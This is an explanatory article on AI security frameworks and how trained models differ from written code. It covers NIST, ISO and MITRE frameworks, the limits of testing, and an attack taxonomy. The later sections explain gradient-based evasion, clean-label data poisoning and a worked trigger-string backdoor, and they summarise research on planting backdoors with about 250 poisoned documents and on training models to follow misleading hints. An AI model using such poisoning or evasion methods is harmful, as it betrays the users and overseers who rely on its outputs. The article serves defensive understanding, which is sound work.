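# AI security frameworks and how they differ from cybersecurity frameworks for software

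## What is an AI security framework?

A security framework is a set of rules, processes and tools that an organisation uses to decide what to protect, how to protect it, and how to check that the protection works. An AI security framework is one for systems that contain a model, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Banks use models to flag suspicious card payments, hospitals use them to read scans, and many people now use them to write text and code. Most of these systems are largely ordinary software with a model as one component, so AI security frameworks borrow heavily from the practices organisations developed for protecting software in the decades before models arrived.

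### What a framework does for ordinary software

A bank's payment system might have a database of accounts, programs that move money between them, a website, several hundred employees with passwords, and a dozen suppliers whose code runs inside it. Nobody can keep in mind every way it might fail or a thief might get in. If the bank bought whatever protection its staff happened to think of, it could easily end up with three products protecting the website and no one in charge of the backups. A framework gives the bank a list of safeguards, called controls, that other people have already thought through. The bank can compare its own safeguards with the list, spend its money on the gaps, and show a regulator what it did. Some controls are technical, such as a setting that limits who may change a file, and some are organisational, such as a rule that two people must approve a large transfer.

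Security specialists usually aim to protect three properties of information: confidentiality, integrity and availability. A bank loses confidentiality if a stranger can read a customer's balance, integrity if the stranger can change it, and availability if the customer cannot get at the account, whether because of an attack or a server fire. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (Ross and Swanson, 2004) had US agencies rate their systems by how much harm the loss of each property would do. Its definitions, reproduced in InterPARES Trust's *NIST FIPS 199 2004*, are a little broader than the everyday ones. Confidentiality covers limits on disclosure as well as on access, and integrity includes authenticity, so a forged payment order counts as a loss of integrity even if nobody tampered with the database.

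The three goals can conflict. An extra backup makes the accounts easier to restore but gives a thief another copy to steal. Locking an account after three wrong passwords keeps strangers out, but it also lets any stranger lock the customer out. An organisation therefore has to decide which losses matter most, and frameworks are largely a way to make people decide this deliberately.

### Four kinds of framework

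People use "framework" for documents that do different things. Some list the results an organisation should aim for, some list safeguards, some set requirements for how managers run security, and some describe what attackers do.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, lists outcomes that any organisation might want in version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework (NIST, 2024). The framework leaves open how to reach them, and NIST warns that they "are not a checklist of actions to perform". The outcomes are grouped under six broad functions, each divided into categories and then into narrower outcomes. A companion guide (NIST, 2024) gives everyday tasks for each function, and the table shows one task per function.

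| Function | Outcome | An everyday task |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | The organisation has a strategy and policy for security risk, and someone oversees them | Write security requirements into suppliers' contracts |
| Identify | The organisation understands its current risks | Keep an inventory of hardware, software and services, if only in a spreadsheet |
| Protect | The organisation uses safeguards against those risks | Give each employee a separate account that opens only what the job needs |
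| Detect | Staff find and analyse possible attacks | Collect logs from several sources and look for unauthorised activity |
| Respond | Staff act on an incident once they have found it | Follow a response plan, and notify customers where contracts require it |
| Recover | Staff restore whatever the incident damaged | Check that backups are intact before using them |

NIST wants organisations to carry out the first four functions continuously and keep the last two ready, rather than treat the functions as stages. An organisation applies the list by recording which outcomes it achieves now and which it wants to achieve, then planning work to close the gap. NIST also publishes profiles, which are versions of the framework with priorities and advice for one field, such as manufacturing, finance or telecommunications.

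A bank that has chosen "limit access to the accounts" as an outcome still has to decide what to install and whom to instruct. A control catalogue can help it decide. One example is NIST's 492-page *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53. NIST writes it for US federal systems, and organisations outside government may use it voluntarily. It groups controls into 20 families. Some, such as Access Control and Incident Response, are familiar parts of security, but others deal with personnel, buildings and the choice of suppliers, because the catalogue covers human error and natural disasters as well as hostile attacks.

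NIST considers both how strong a control's mechanism is and how much confidence anyone can have that it works. A lock may be strong, but if nobody has ever tried it, there is little basis for confidence in it. Organisations apply only part of NIST's catalogue of controls. They start with a ready-made selection or with an overlay, which is a selection adjusted for one kind of system.

ISO/IEC 27001 is a management standard against which organisations can be certified, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The current edition (ISO/IEC, 2022) sets requirements for an "information security management system", meaning the way an organisation assesses its risks, treats them and keeps improving. The requirements are meant for organisations of any size or type, and an organisation that claims conformity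 must meet all of those in clauses 4 to 10. According to ISO, such a system uses a risk management process to preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022*, a summary from the American National Standards Institute, includes a review by top management at planned intervals and describes how organisations obtain certification from outside bodies. A customer who sees the certificate has good reason to think that the organisation looks for its risks and deals with them, but knows less about whether its website currently has a flaw.

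MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, approaches security from the attacker's side. MITRE (2026) describes its ATT&CK as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, based on observations of real attacks. A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve during an attack, such as gaining access to the network. A technique is a way of achieving it, such as sending an email with a malicious attachment. The version described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), which came out on 13 October, has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks, and 703 strategies for detecting them. A security team can use the list to check whether its own monitoring would detect each technique.

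These documents fit together reasonably well. Suppose the bank worries that one clerk's stolen password could expose every account. The Cybersecurity Framework covers this under Protect, in the category Identity Management, Authentication, and Access Control. SP 800-53 lists the specific controls. An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor will want evidence that the bank assessed the risk and decided what to do about it, and ATT&CK describes how real intruders have used stolen passwords. NIST publishes tables that match SP 800-53 to the Cybersecurity Framework and to ISO/IEC 27001, but cautions that the matches are not always one to one and that judging them can be subjective.

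### How a model is built and used

A programmer who wanted to catch fraudulent card payments could write a rule that holds any payment above £1,000 made abroad. Anyone who doubts the rule can find the line of code, read it and change it.

To build a model for the same purpose, engineers start with training data, perhaps several million past payments, each labeled as legitimate or fraudulent. A program then trains the model by using this data to find good values for the numbers inside it, called weights.

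A toy case shows how this works. Suppose the model uses only two facts about a payment: its size in hundreds of pounds, and whether it took place abroad (1 for yes, 0 for no). It multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up:

score = w₁ × size + w₂ × abroad

The bank wants fraudulent payments to score 1 and honest ones 0. Training begins with arbitrary weights, say 0.1 and 0.2. A payment of £300 made abroad then scores 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5. The payment is labelled as fraud, so its score is 0.5 too low. The training program adds to each weight a small fixed rate times the error times the number that the weight multiplies. With a rate of 0.05, the first weight becomes 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.175 and the second becomes 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.225. The same payment would now score 0.75, which is closer to 1. The program repeats this step for each payment, usually going through the whole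 collection many times, until the errors stop shrinking.

Large models have billions of weights arranged in layers, with the results of one layer feeding the next. Each adjustment takes more arithmetic, but training still changes every weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error.

Training the model produces a file of numbers. The engineers test the model on examples they held back from training, copy the file to the computers that handle live payments, and write ordinary software to pass each new payment through the model. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), uses the word "prediction" for the model's output, even when the output concerns something that has already happened.

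In most systems the weights stay fixed while the model is in use. The fraud model does not learn from the payments it scores. To include those payments, the bank's engineers have to train the model again and replace the file. They may start from scratch or continue training an existing model on their own new data, which is called fine-tuning. Companies that can't afford to train a large model from scratch often fine-tune one built by another company, and then depend on that company much as they depend on a software supplier.

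A language model is trained on text and produces text in response to text. The first and longest stage of its training requires no human labeling. The training program takes a passage, has the model predict the next piece of it, and adjusts the model's weights according to how far off the prediction was. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of useful answers. In use, the model produces a short piece of text, often part of a word. The software adds that piece to the existing text and runs the model again on the result.

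The input is called the prompt. A company that offers a chat service usually puts a system prompt before the user's message. ETSI describes the system prompt as instructions that often define the model's tone, rules and context. The system prompt and the user's message both reach the model as text, which is important for understanding the attacks on language models.

An agent is a model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. A program around the model checks each output for a command, such as one to search a mailbox or refund a customer. If it finds one, it carries out the command, adds the result to the prompt, and runs the model again. A person may notice a chat assistant's bad answer before acting on it, but an agent may have already issued a mistaken refund before anyone can step in.

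### Rules, processes and tools for a model

The bank's fraud model gives it new things to protect, and the three properties from ordinary security cover them well, up to a point. The training data need confidentiality because they contain customers' payments, and so do the weights, because a thief who copies that one file has the model. The file also needs integrity, because anyone who can alter it can change which payments the bank stops. The model needs availability because payments queue up or go through unchecked when it goes down.

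A security problem is harder to detect when a fraud-detection model misjudges a payment even though its files are unchanged. A fraudster may have found a kind of payment that the model fails to flag, and a check for altered files would not reveal this.

An AI security framework is an organised set of rules, processes and tools for protecting a system that contains a model. It has to cover both kinds of problem. The bank example shows most clearly what these rules, processes and tools are.

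An AI security framework might require a record of who supplied each collection of training data, when, and what has changed since. If a bank learns that one supplier's files were corrupt, its engineers can use the record to find the models trained on those files and retrain them, instead of distrusting every model the bank owns. Documenting data, models and prompts is one of ETSI's 13 principles.

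A process is a series of steps with people responsible for them, such as the steps for approving a retrained model. The bank retrains its model every few months as customers' habits change. The software change log shows only that one file has replaced another of the same size, with no code changed, yet the new model may treat any payment differently from the old one. So somebody outside the team runs both models on the same payments, held back from training, and compares the results for the whole set and for particular groups, such as small shops or customers abroad. A tester tries to get fraudulent payments through. A named manager signs the approval, and the engineers keep the old weights in case they need to restore the previous model. ETSI also has principles for testing and updates, but the steps here are only an illustration.

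A tool is software that does part of the work, such as a program that monitors the model's outputs. Say the model normally holds two payments in a thousand. If it holds thirty in a thousand one afternoon, or none at all, the program sends an alert. The cause could be an attack, a broken data feed, or the first day of the sales. Someone has to investigate, because the cause can't be determined from the count alone. The tool is therefore of little use without a process that determines who receives the alert at three in the morning and a rule that lets that person switch the model off.

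All three resemble practices in ordinary software security, where organisations also record where code came from, approve changes and collect logs. The main difference for the bank's security staff is what they have to examine.

### What "AI security" refers to

US government documents will use two names for AI. The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order President Trump signed on 29 September, requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". According to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the order gives the new name the existing legal definition of AI and does not require changes to earlier documents, so both names refer to the same systems for now. The definition may change, since MeriTalk reports that the president's science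 adviser has 60 days to propose a new one to put into law.

The new name already appears in security frameworks. NIST has been preparing overlays of SP 800-53 for AI, with separate selections of controls planned for language-model assistants, predictive models like the bank's, and agents. On 20 October the project became *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, though its earlier drafts keep "Securing AI Systems" in their titles. The new name is likely to confuse readers in two ways. In the AI field, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* points out, superintelligence is a theoretical stage at which machines surpass people in every domain, and a card-fraud model does not fit that description. In SP 800-53, SI has long stood for a family of controls called System and Information Integrity, so a control numbered SI-7 is not specific to AI.

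The ambiguity of "AI security" is more troublesome, because people use the term for three different activities. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a NIST draft (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025), labels them Secure, Defend and Thwart.

"Secure" means protecting AI systems, such as the bank's fraud model, from people who would steal or manipulate them.

"Defend" means using AI to protect other things. The bank might use a language model to sort the thousands of alerts its security team receives each day. A June 2026 White House order includes provisions for wider use of AI-powered cybersecurity tools in government and critical infrastructure, according to Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*. The order's title, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, doesn't specify which kind of AI security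 it promotes.

"Thwart" means resisting attackers who use AI. For example, in the October release of ATT&CK, MITRE added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to its record of campaigns. An organization can be the target of such an attack without owning any AI models, and most of what would protect it is ordinary security.

NIST draws the three activities as overlapping circles, and Barbara Cuthill, who co-wrote the draft, expects that every organisation will eventually have to deal with all of them. For example, the language model that sorts the bank's alerts is itself an AI system the bank has to protect, because an intruder who can insert text into an alert has a way to influence it. Still, the activities require different work and different evidence. A test in which a language model finds flaws in a website provides evidence about attackers who use AI, but little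 about how well the bank's fraud model would withstand manipulation. From here on, "AI security" means the protection of AI systems.

Even in that narrower sense, AI security is not clearly a separate field. ETSI counts it as a subset of cybersecurity, and NIST similarly includes AI systems among the technologies to which its Cybersecurity Framework applies. This view seems right, though incomplete. The fraud model runs on the bank's computers, behind the bank's passwords, and a thief who wants the model's weights will probably try the usual methods of breaking in before more sophisticated ones.

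But ETSI also argues that AI needs separate requirements because it has distinct differences from traditional software. The risks it lists include data poisoning, in which an attacker plants or alters training data, and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read. AI security can be part of cybersecurity and still need its own requirements. Whether it needs a separate framework or only an addition to existing ones depends on how much a trained model differs from written code.

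## Why is a trained model harder to test and repair than written code?

Suppose a bank wants to hold every foreign payment above £1,000, but its programmer types £10,000 by mistake. A tester enters a foreign payment of £1,500, and the program lets it through. The tester knows this is wrong because the bank wrote the rule down. A programmer finds the line with the extra zero, corrects it and reruns the test, and the program now holds the payment. It will keep doing so unless someone changes the program.

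Ordinary software security assumes that people have written down what the program should do, that a flaw is at a specific place in the code, that patching that place removes the flaw, and that a test that passes now will keep passing. This small repair relied on all four assumptions.

Software only roughly meets these assumptions. Specifications have gaps, and patches break other features often enough that programmers routinely rerun old tests after a change (regression testing). The assumptions still hold well enough for companies to organise their security work around them, but they hold much less well for a trained model.

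An appendix to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide, describes how AI risks differ from those of traditional software. It warns that changes during training, intended or not, may fundamentally alter how a system performs, that developers struggle to decide what to test, and that they cannot predict or detect side effects except by statistical measures. NIST is revising the framework, and in August 2026 it still described the new version as in progress. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change, which does not affect the warnings about testing. The appendix lists these difficulties but does not explain why they arise. Going through the bank's repair again, with a model in place of the rule, helps show why.

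### Nobody wrote down what the model should do

A goal such as "hold fraudulent payments and let honest ones through" isn't enough for a tester to decide whether the bank's model should have held a particular payment of £340 to a garden centre in Lyon. Under the written rule, the answer follows from the amount and the country. With the model, the tester has to know whether the payment was fraudulent, and the best evidence is a label added later, perhaps because a customer complained. If nobody noticed a fraud, the payment is labelled "legitimate", and a model that correctly flags it is marked wrong. NIST notes more generally that the "ground truth", meaning the correct answers against which to score a model, may not exist or may not be available.

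Tests are also harder to choose without a written rule. A tester who reads the bank's rule can see that the outcome depends only on whether a payment is foreign and whether it is above £1,000, so a few payments on either side of each boundary will test it well. A trained model has boundaries too, but nobody chose them, and in a large model nobody can work them out by reading the weights. NIST adds that, "for all but the simplest of cases", developers cannot document AI systems to the standard expected of engineered software.

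### A flaw with no location

A repair goes wrong even in the two-weight fraud model from the previous section, which is one of those simplest cases. Suppose its weights are 0.1 for the payment's size in hundreds of pounds and 0.2 for a payment made abroad, and the bank holds any payment that scores above 0.5. A thief's foreign payment of £200 scores 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, so it goes through.

Neither weight is wrong in the way the extra zero was, so the engineers can only train the model further. They run one step on the thief's payment that the model missed, at the same rate as before, 0.05. The score was 0.6 too low, so the first weight becomes 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.16 and the second becomes 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.23. The payment now scores 0.55, so the bank would hold it.

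This repair lowered the amount above which the bank holds domestic payments from £500 to about £313, because the first weight multiplies the size of every payment. A customer who spends £400 on a table in her own town now has her payment held because of a fraud abroad. The engineers could spare her by raising only the second weight, to 0.35, but then the bank would hold foreign payments above £150 instead of £300. No pair of weights changes the result for the thief's payment alone, though a programmer could do that in written code with one extra line.

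A large model has billions of weights, so training can make it handle different cases separately to a far greater extent than a small model. But engineers usually can't reliably tell which weights to change, and training still adjusts weights that the model also uses for other inputs.

### Removing one behaviour can change others

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when engineers try to remove one known bad behaviour. They first created the behaviour by training two fairly small language models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to follow hints towards wrong answers. The training set had 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 80% of which came with such a hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had endorsed option E. The researchers then took the questions that a model answered correctly without a hint and counted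 how often it switched to the answer the hint suggested when the hint was there. Qwen3-4B switched 71.9% of the time, up from 19.8% before this training.

They then compared several repairs. Fine-tuning used 1,000 hinted questions paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. Reinforcement learning had the model produce its own answers and rewarded the correct ones. Unlearning adjusted the weights to make the hint-following answers less likely. The team's own method, PEARL, is a form of reinforcement learning that also starts the model partway through a hint-following answer and rewards it for recovering. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on 200 questions the team had held back. Results for each repair are averaged over three runs.

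| Repair | Switched to the hinted answer | Correct without a hint | Correct with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 46.8% | 9.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.9% | 47.4% | 45.6% |
| Unlearning | 0.6% | 39.5% | 0.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.8% | 25.1% | 1.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 1.3% | 40.8% | 41.6% |
| PEARL | 1.6% | 49.7% | 48.1% |

After unlearning, the model almost never followed hints, so unlearning would look like the best choice in a test of hint-following alone. But the model also got almost every hinted question wrong and scored about seven percentage points lower on questions without hints. Reinforcement learning alone left the bad behaviour in place and damaged nearly everything else. PEARL and plain fine-tuning did well on all three measures, so bad side effects are not inevitable.

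Further training could also weaken the repairs. In a follow-up test, He and colleagues trained the repaired models on 6,000 reasoning examples that had nothing to do with hints. The rate of hint-following in GPT-OSS-20B rose from 5.9% to 11.1% in the version repaired by fine-tuning, and from 2.0% to 4.1% in the version repaired with PEARL. In the fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, however, it only moved from 3.9% to 4.5%, which is within the variation between runs. It would be very odd for an improvement to one software feature to partly undo a patch to an unrelated one. Researchers had deliberately trained these models to misbehave, though, and a fault that arises by itself in a larger model may be easier or harder to remove.

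Fine-tuning a model on one subject can also cause faults in others. When He et al. trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, 29.5% of its answers to unrelated, open-ended questions became harmful, as judged by another model. A user who mentioned being bored might get a suggestion to try expired medicines. An engineer who reran only the coding tests would have missed these harmful answers.

It is harder to say how common such side effects are. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) looked for them in ten language models with up to seven billion weights. They tried to reduce one kind of stereotyping at a time (by race, religion, gender or profession), then scored the model on all four. A model scores well if it favors neither a stereotype nor its opposite, and favors both over an irrelevant sentence. Scores improved significantly on the intended kind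 of stereotyping in 20.6% of cases, and worsened significantly in 31.5% of the checks on the other kinds. Chand and colleagues think this happens because models learn these concepts as overlapping, which is plausible, though their scores measure only the results. They used quick fixes, such as editing one layer or adding an instruction to the prompt, so the percentages may not apply to careful retraining.

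Some side effects are mild. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compared a model with a version of it trained to forget Harry Potter. The altered model's completions about other named subjects were somewhat vaguer and less accurate, but its completions barely differed on two other sets of prompts. The tool in *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) detected side effects with up to 95% accuracy in three scenarios, without access to the fine-tuning data. However, researchers already knew about the kinds of side effect in those scenarios, while an engineer who has just repaired a model doesn't know what to look for.

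So after any retraining, the bank has to test much more than the behaviour it wanted to fix. This also makes it harder to decide when an incident is over. The report from NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents warns that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response.

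### What 3,000 passed tests prove

Suppose a company runs a customer-service assistant built on a language model. Its testers try 3,000 independently chosen requests of the kind customers send and find no failures. How often might the assistant still fail?

If it fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance that it passes n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this comes to 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05. So a model that fails once in a thousand requests would pass all 3,000 tests about one time in twenty, and a worse model would do so less often. Statisticians therefore put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.1%. In general, the bound after n tests without a failure is roughly 3/n.

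At a million requests a day, an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate allows about 1,000 failures a day. The true figure could be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the company would need about three million tests without a failure. If it then retrains the model, those results apply to weights it no longer uses, and strictly speaking it has to start the count again.

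The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that real requests resemble them, and both assumptions are easy to break. Testing 3,000 rewordings of 30 questions provides much less evidence than testing 3,000 separate questions, and an attacker will choose requests that do not resemble the tests. Suppose one ordinary request in ten million happens to contain wording that makes the assistant reveal another customer's details. The chance that 3,000 ordinary requests include such wording is about 0.03%, but an attacker who discovers it can use it every time, so the failure rate for that attacker is close to 100%. Evasion and prompt injection are ways of finding or constructing such inputs.

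Random tests of an ordinary program give the same weak bound. But a programmer can also read the code, see that every foreign payment above £1,000 takes the same path, and draw conclusions about payments that nobody tested. For small, critical programs, engineers can sometimes prove that no input will break a stated rule. With a large model, they have little more than the test results.

### Randomness is not the main difference

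People often explain this difficulty by saying that traditional software is predictable and AI is random. Cisco, which sells AI security products, lists non-determinism first among six differences in its white paper *Comparing AI Application Security to Traditional Cybersecurity* (2025). *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) also contrasts deterministic traditional systems with probabilistic AI.

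Language models often give different answers to the same question, but much of the randomness comes from the ordinary software around the model. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Engineers can set the software to take the most probable piece every time. Small differences may remain, because busy servers can do the arithmetic in a different order and round it differently. Engineers can remove those too, though this usually slows the model down. The bank's fraud model makes no random choice and gives the same payment the same score every time.

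Ordinary software can be unpredictable as well. If two people withdraw money from a joint account at the same moment through different servers, the result may depend on which message arrives first. Such faults are hard to reproduce. But the bank has a rule that the balance must not fall below zero, so a negative balance is clearly a fault, and a programmer can look for the code that allowed it.

Making a model deterministic makes its mistakes repeat, but doesn't help anyone recognise them, because there is still no specification of the learned behaviour to check the model against. The two-weight model is deterministic, and it let the thief's £200 through every time. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz are closer to the real difficulty in pointing out that secure code does not guarantee a secure model.

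Randomness does make testing and incident investigation harder. Testers have to try each attack more than once, because an attack that works 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from the same NIST workshop that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents difficult to reproduce.

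### The parts that are still ordinary software

The four assumptions still hold for most of the system around a model. Cisco argues for specialised products but concedes that AI "is still fundamentally software" and relies on familiar measures to protect its infrastructure and control access.

The bank's fraud model runs on servers with an operating system that needs updates. Other programs send it payments through an interface, which should reject requests from strangers. Engineers load the weights with libraries, which are collections of code written by other people. A flaw in a library is in a specific place in its code, and there is usually a patch for it. The servers also hold credentials, such as passwords and access keys, which the bank can replace if someone steals them. For each of these parts, the bank can write down what should happen, test it, and fix the code when the test fails.

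The same is true of the program that carries out an agent's commands. If the bank lets an agent issue refunds, a programmer can add a line of code that refuses any refund above £50 without a manager's approval. A tester can check that limit with ordinary software tests, and the limit applies whatever text the model produces.

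## How can attackers manipulate a model when the software around it has no flaw?

Suppose the bank has installed every update, replaced every weak password and checked its code, and no one can find a flaw in its software. Strangers can still send payments to the fraud model, because the bank built it to score strangers' payments. The bank also trains the model on records of what those strangers did. An attacker can therefore manipulate the model through the payments it scores or the records it is trained on, without breaking into anything.

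*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of such attacks, classifies them by the kind of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and what the attacker wants, controls and knows. It leaves break-ins to the computers around a model to ordinary security taxonomies. Its summary lists four groups of attack for generative systems, which produce text or images. It lists the same groups, except misuse, for predictive systems such as the fraud model.

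| Attack | When it happens | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | In use | A way to send inputs to the model | A wrong judgement on a chosen input |
| Poisoning | During training | Control over some training data, or over the model itself | A model that is worse in general, or wrong in chosen cases |
| Privacy attack | In use | Permission to send queries and see the answers | Facts about the training data, or a copy of the model |
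| Misuse | Mostly in use | An account, or the weights | Help that the developer trained the model to refuse |

"Privacy" here covers what security specialists usually call confidentiality, so copying a model counts as a privacy attack even if it reveals nothing about any person. Attackers can also target availability, for example with inputs that make a model do far more computation than usual. Prompt injection has no separate row because attackers can use it for several of these purposes.

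### Evasion

During training, the program keeps each example fixed and changes the weights to make the error smaller. An attacker who wants to evade the finished model does the reverse, keeping the weights fixed and changing the example to make the error larger. The change has to be small, or the input would no longer serve the attacker's purpose. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

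The original input x is a list of numbers, called features, and y is the correct answer. The term f(x + δ) is the model's output for the altered input, and L measures how wrong that output is. The attacker may change each feature by at most ε. In a photograph, the features are the brightness values of the pixels. If ε is small enough, a person sees no difference. Some attacks instead limit how many features change, or the total size of the change.

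Small changes can add up when a model has many features. Suppose a larger version of the bank's model has 1,000 features, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each feature by at most 0.1. To lower the score, the attacker reduces every feature that has a positive weight and raises every feature that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, but all 1,000 together lower it by 1.0. The bank trained its model to score frauds at 1 and honest payments at 0, so this is enough to give a typical fraud the score of a typical honest payment.

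If someone changed the same features by 0.1 in random directions, their effects on the score would mostly cancel out, and it would typically move by about 0.03 (0.001 × √1000). A tester who adds random noise to payments could therefore conclude that the model is stable.

Large models are not linear, but an attacker who has the weights can calculate, for each feature, whether raising it slightly would increase the error. Training does much the same calculation for the weights. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, one of the attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe, does this calculation once and moves every feature in the direction that increases the error. Later methods repeat this process in smaller steps.

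Attackers who don't have a model's weights can query it repeatedly and work out from its answers which changes to an input help fool it. With recent techniques, this usually takes fewer than 1,000 queries. They can also train a substitute model for the same task, attack that, and try the result on the real one. This often works, apparently because models trained for the same task have similar decision boundaries.

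A firewall would not stop the altered payment, because the payment arrives from a genuine terminal in the correct format, with every value in its permitted range. Access control would not stop it either, because the sender is allowed to make payments. A code scan would find no flaw, because the code multiplies and adds correctly.

Attackers can also evade simple rules. A thief who knows that the bank holds foreign payments above £1,000 will steal £999. But the bank knows exactly which payments that rule lets through, which it doesn't know for the 1,000-feature model.

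The linear example also gives the thief more control than a real thief would have. He can choose the amount, the shop and the time of day, but he can't change the age of the victim's account, and he still has to steal money with the payment. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies of network security in which methods developed for images produced inputs that could not exist in practice.

Evasion is a practical problem, but real attackers seem to use cruder methods than the formula suggests, since it describes the worst case better than the typical one. ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, or used deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. According to prosecutors, one man used wigs to get fake driving licences past the face recognition system, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.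 Another study in the taxonomy examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. It identified 100 as deliberate evasions, whose makers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images rather than calculating what to change.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

Suppose a bank trains a fraud-detection model on past payments and labels a payment "legitimate" when nobody complains about it. A thief who controls two accounts can send payments between them that resemble the fraud he is planning. Since nobody complains, the bank adds them to the training data as legitimate, and the thief has corrupted the data without tampering with the bank's records. Specialists call this clean-label poisoning, because the attacker supplies examples but does not control the labels.

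Each such payment moves the weights the wrong way. In the two-weight model, a foreign payment of £300 labelled "fraud" raised both weights. If the same payment is labelled "legitimate", the training step lowers them from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.025 and 0.175, and the payment's score falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

This makes the model worse at catching foreign fraud in general, and the bank would probably find out when it next measured the model's accuracy. A backdoor is harder to find, because the model behaves normally until someone presents the trigger.

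Suppose the model has a third input, which is 1 if the payment's reference contains a certain odd string of letters and 0 otherwise. Its weight starts at 0. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the number it multiplies, so honest payments, which never contain the string, don't change the third weight. The thief sends himself fifty foreign payments of £300 with the string in the reference. If the rest of the data keep the other weights near 0.1 and 0.2, the third weight ends up at about −0.46. A foreign payment of £700 still scores 0.9, and the bank holds it, but the same payment with the string scores 0.44 and goes through.

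In this toy model, fifty payments are enough whether the bank trains on ten thousand honest payments or ten million. Language models are far more complicated, and researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The attacker would then need more poisoned text as the amount of honest text grew.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested that assumption. The researchers, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Larger models got more text, as is usual, at about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per weight. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random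 through the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and they trained every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The researchers wanted a model that wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. To check this, they measured perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

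The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's training text would have taken roughly 155,000 documents of the same average length.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned ones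 they needed. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion weights. A more useful behaviour, such as making an agent leak files in one particular situation, may take more. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. Honest data never weaken the backdoor in the toy model, but further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor that switched languages. They conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger collections offer more places to plant the same number of documents, but this follows only if the number needed stays flat beyond the sizes they trained.

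The attacker also has to get the documents into the collection, which looks feasible for text from the web. Publishers often distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace the content. A cryptographic fingerprint of each page, an ordinary security control, would reveal the replacement, but it would not reveal poisoning that was already there when the publisher made the list.

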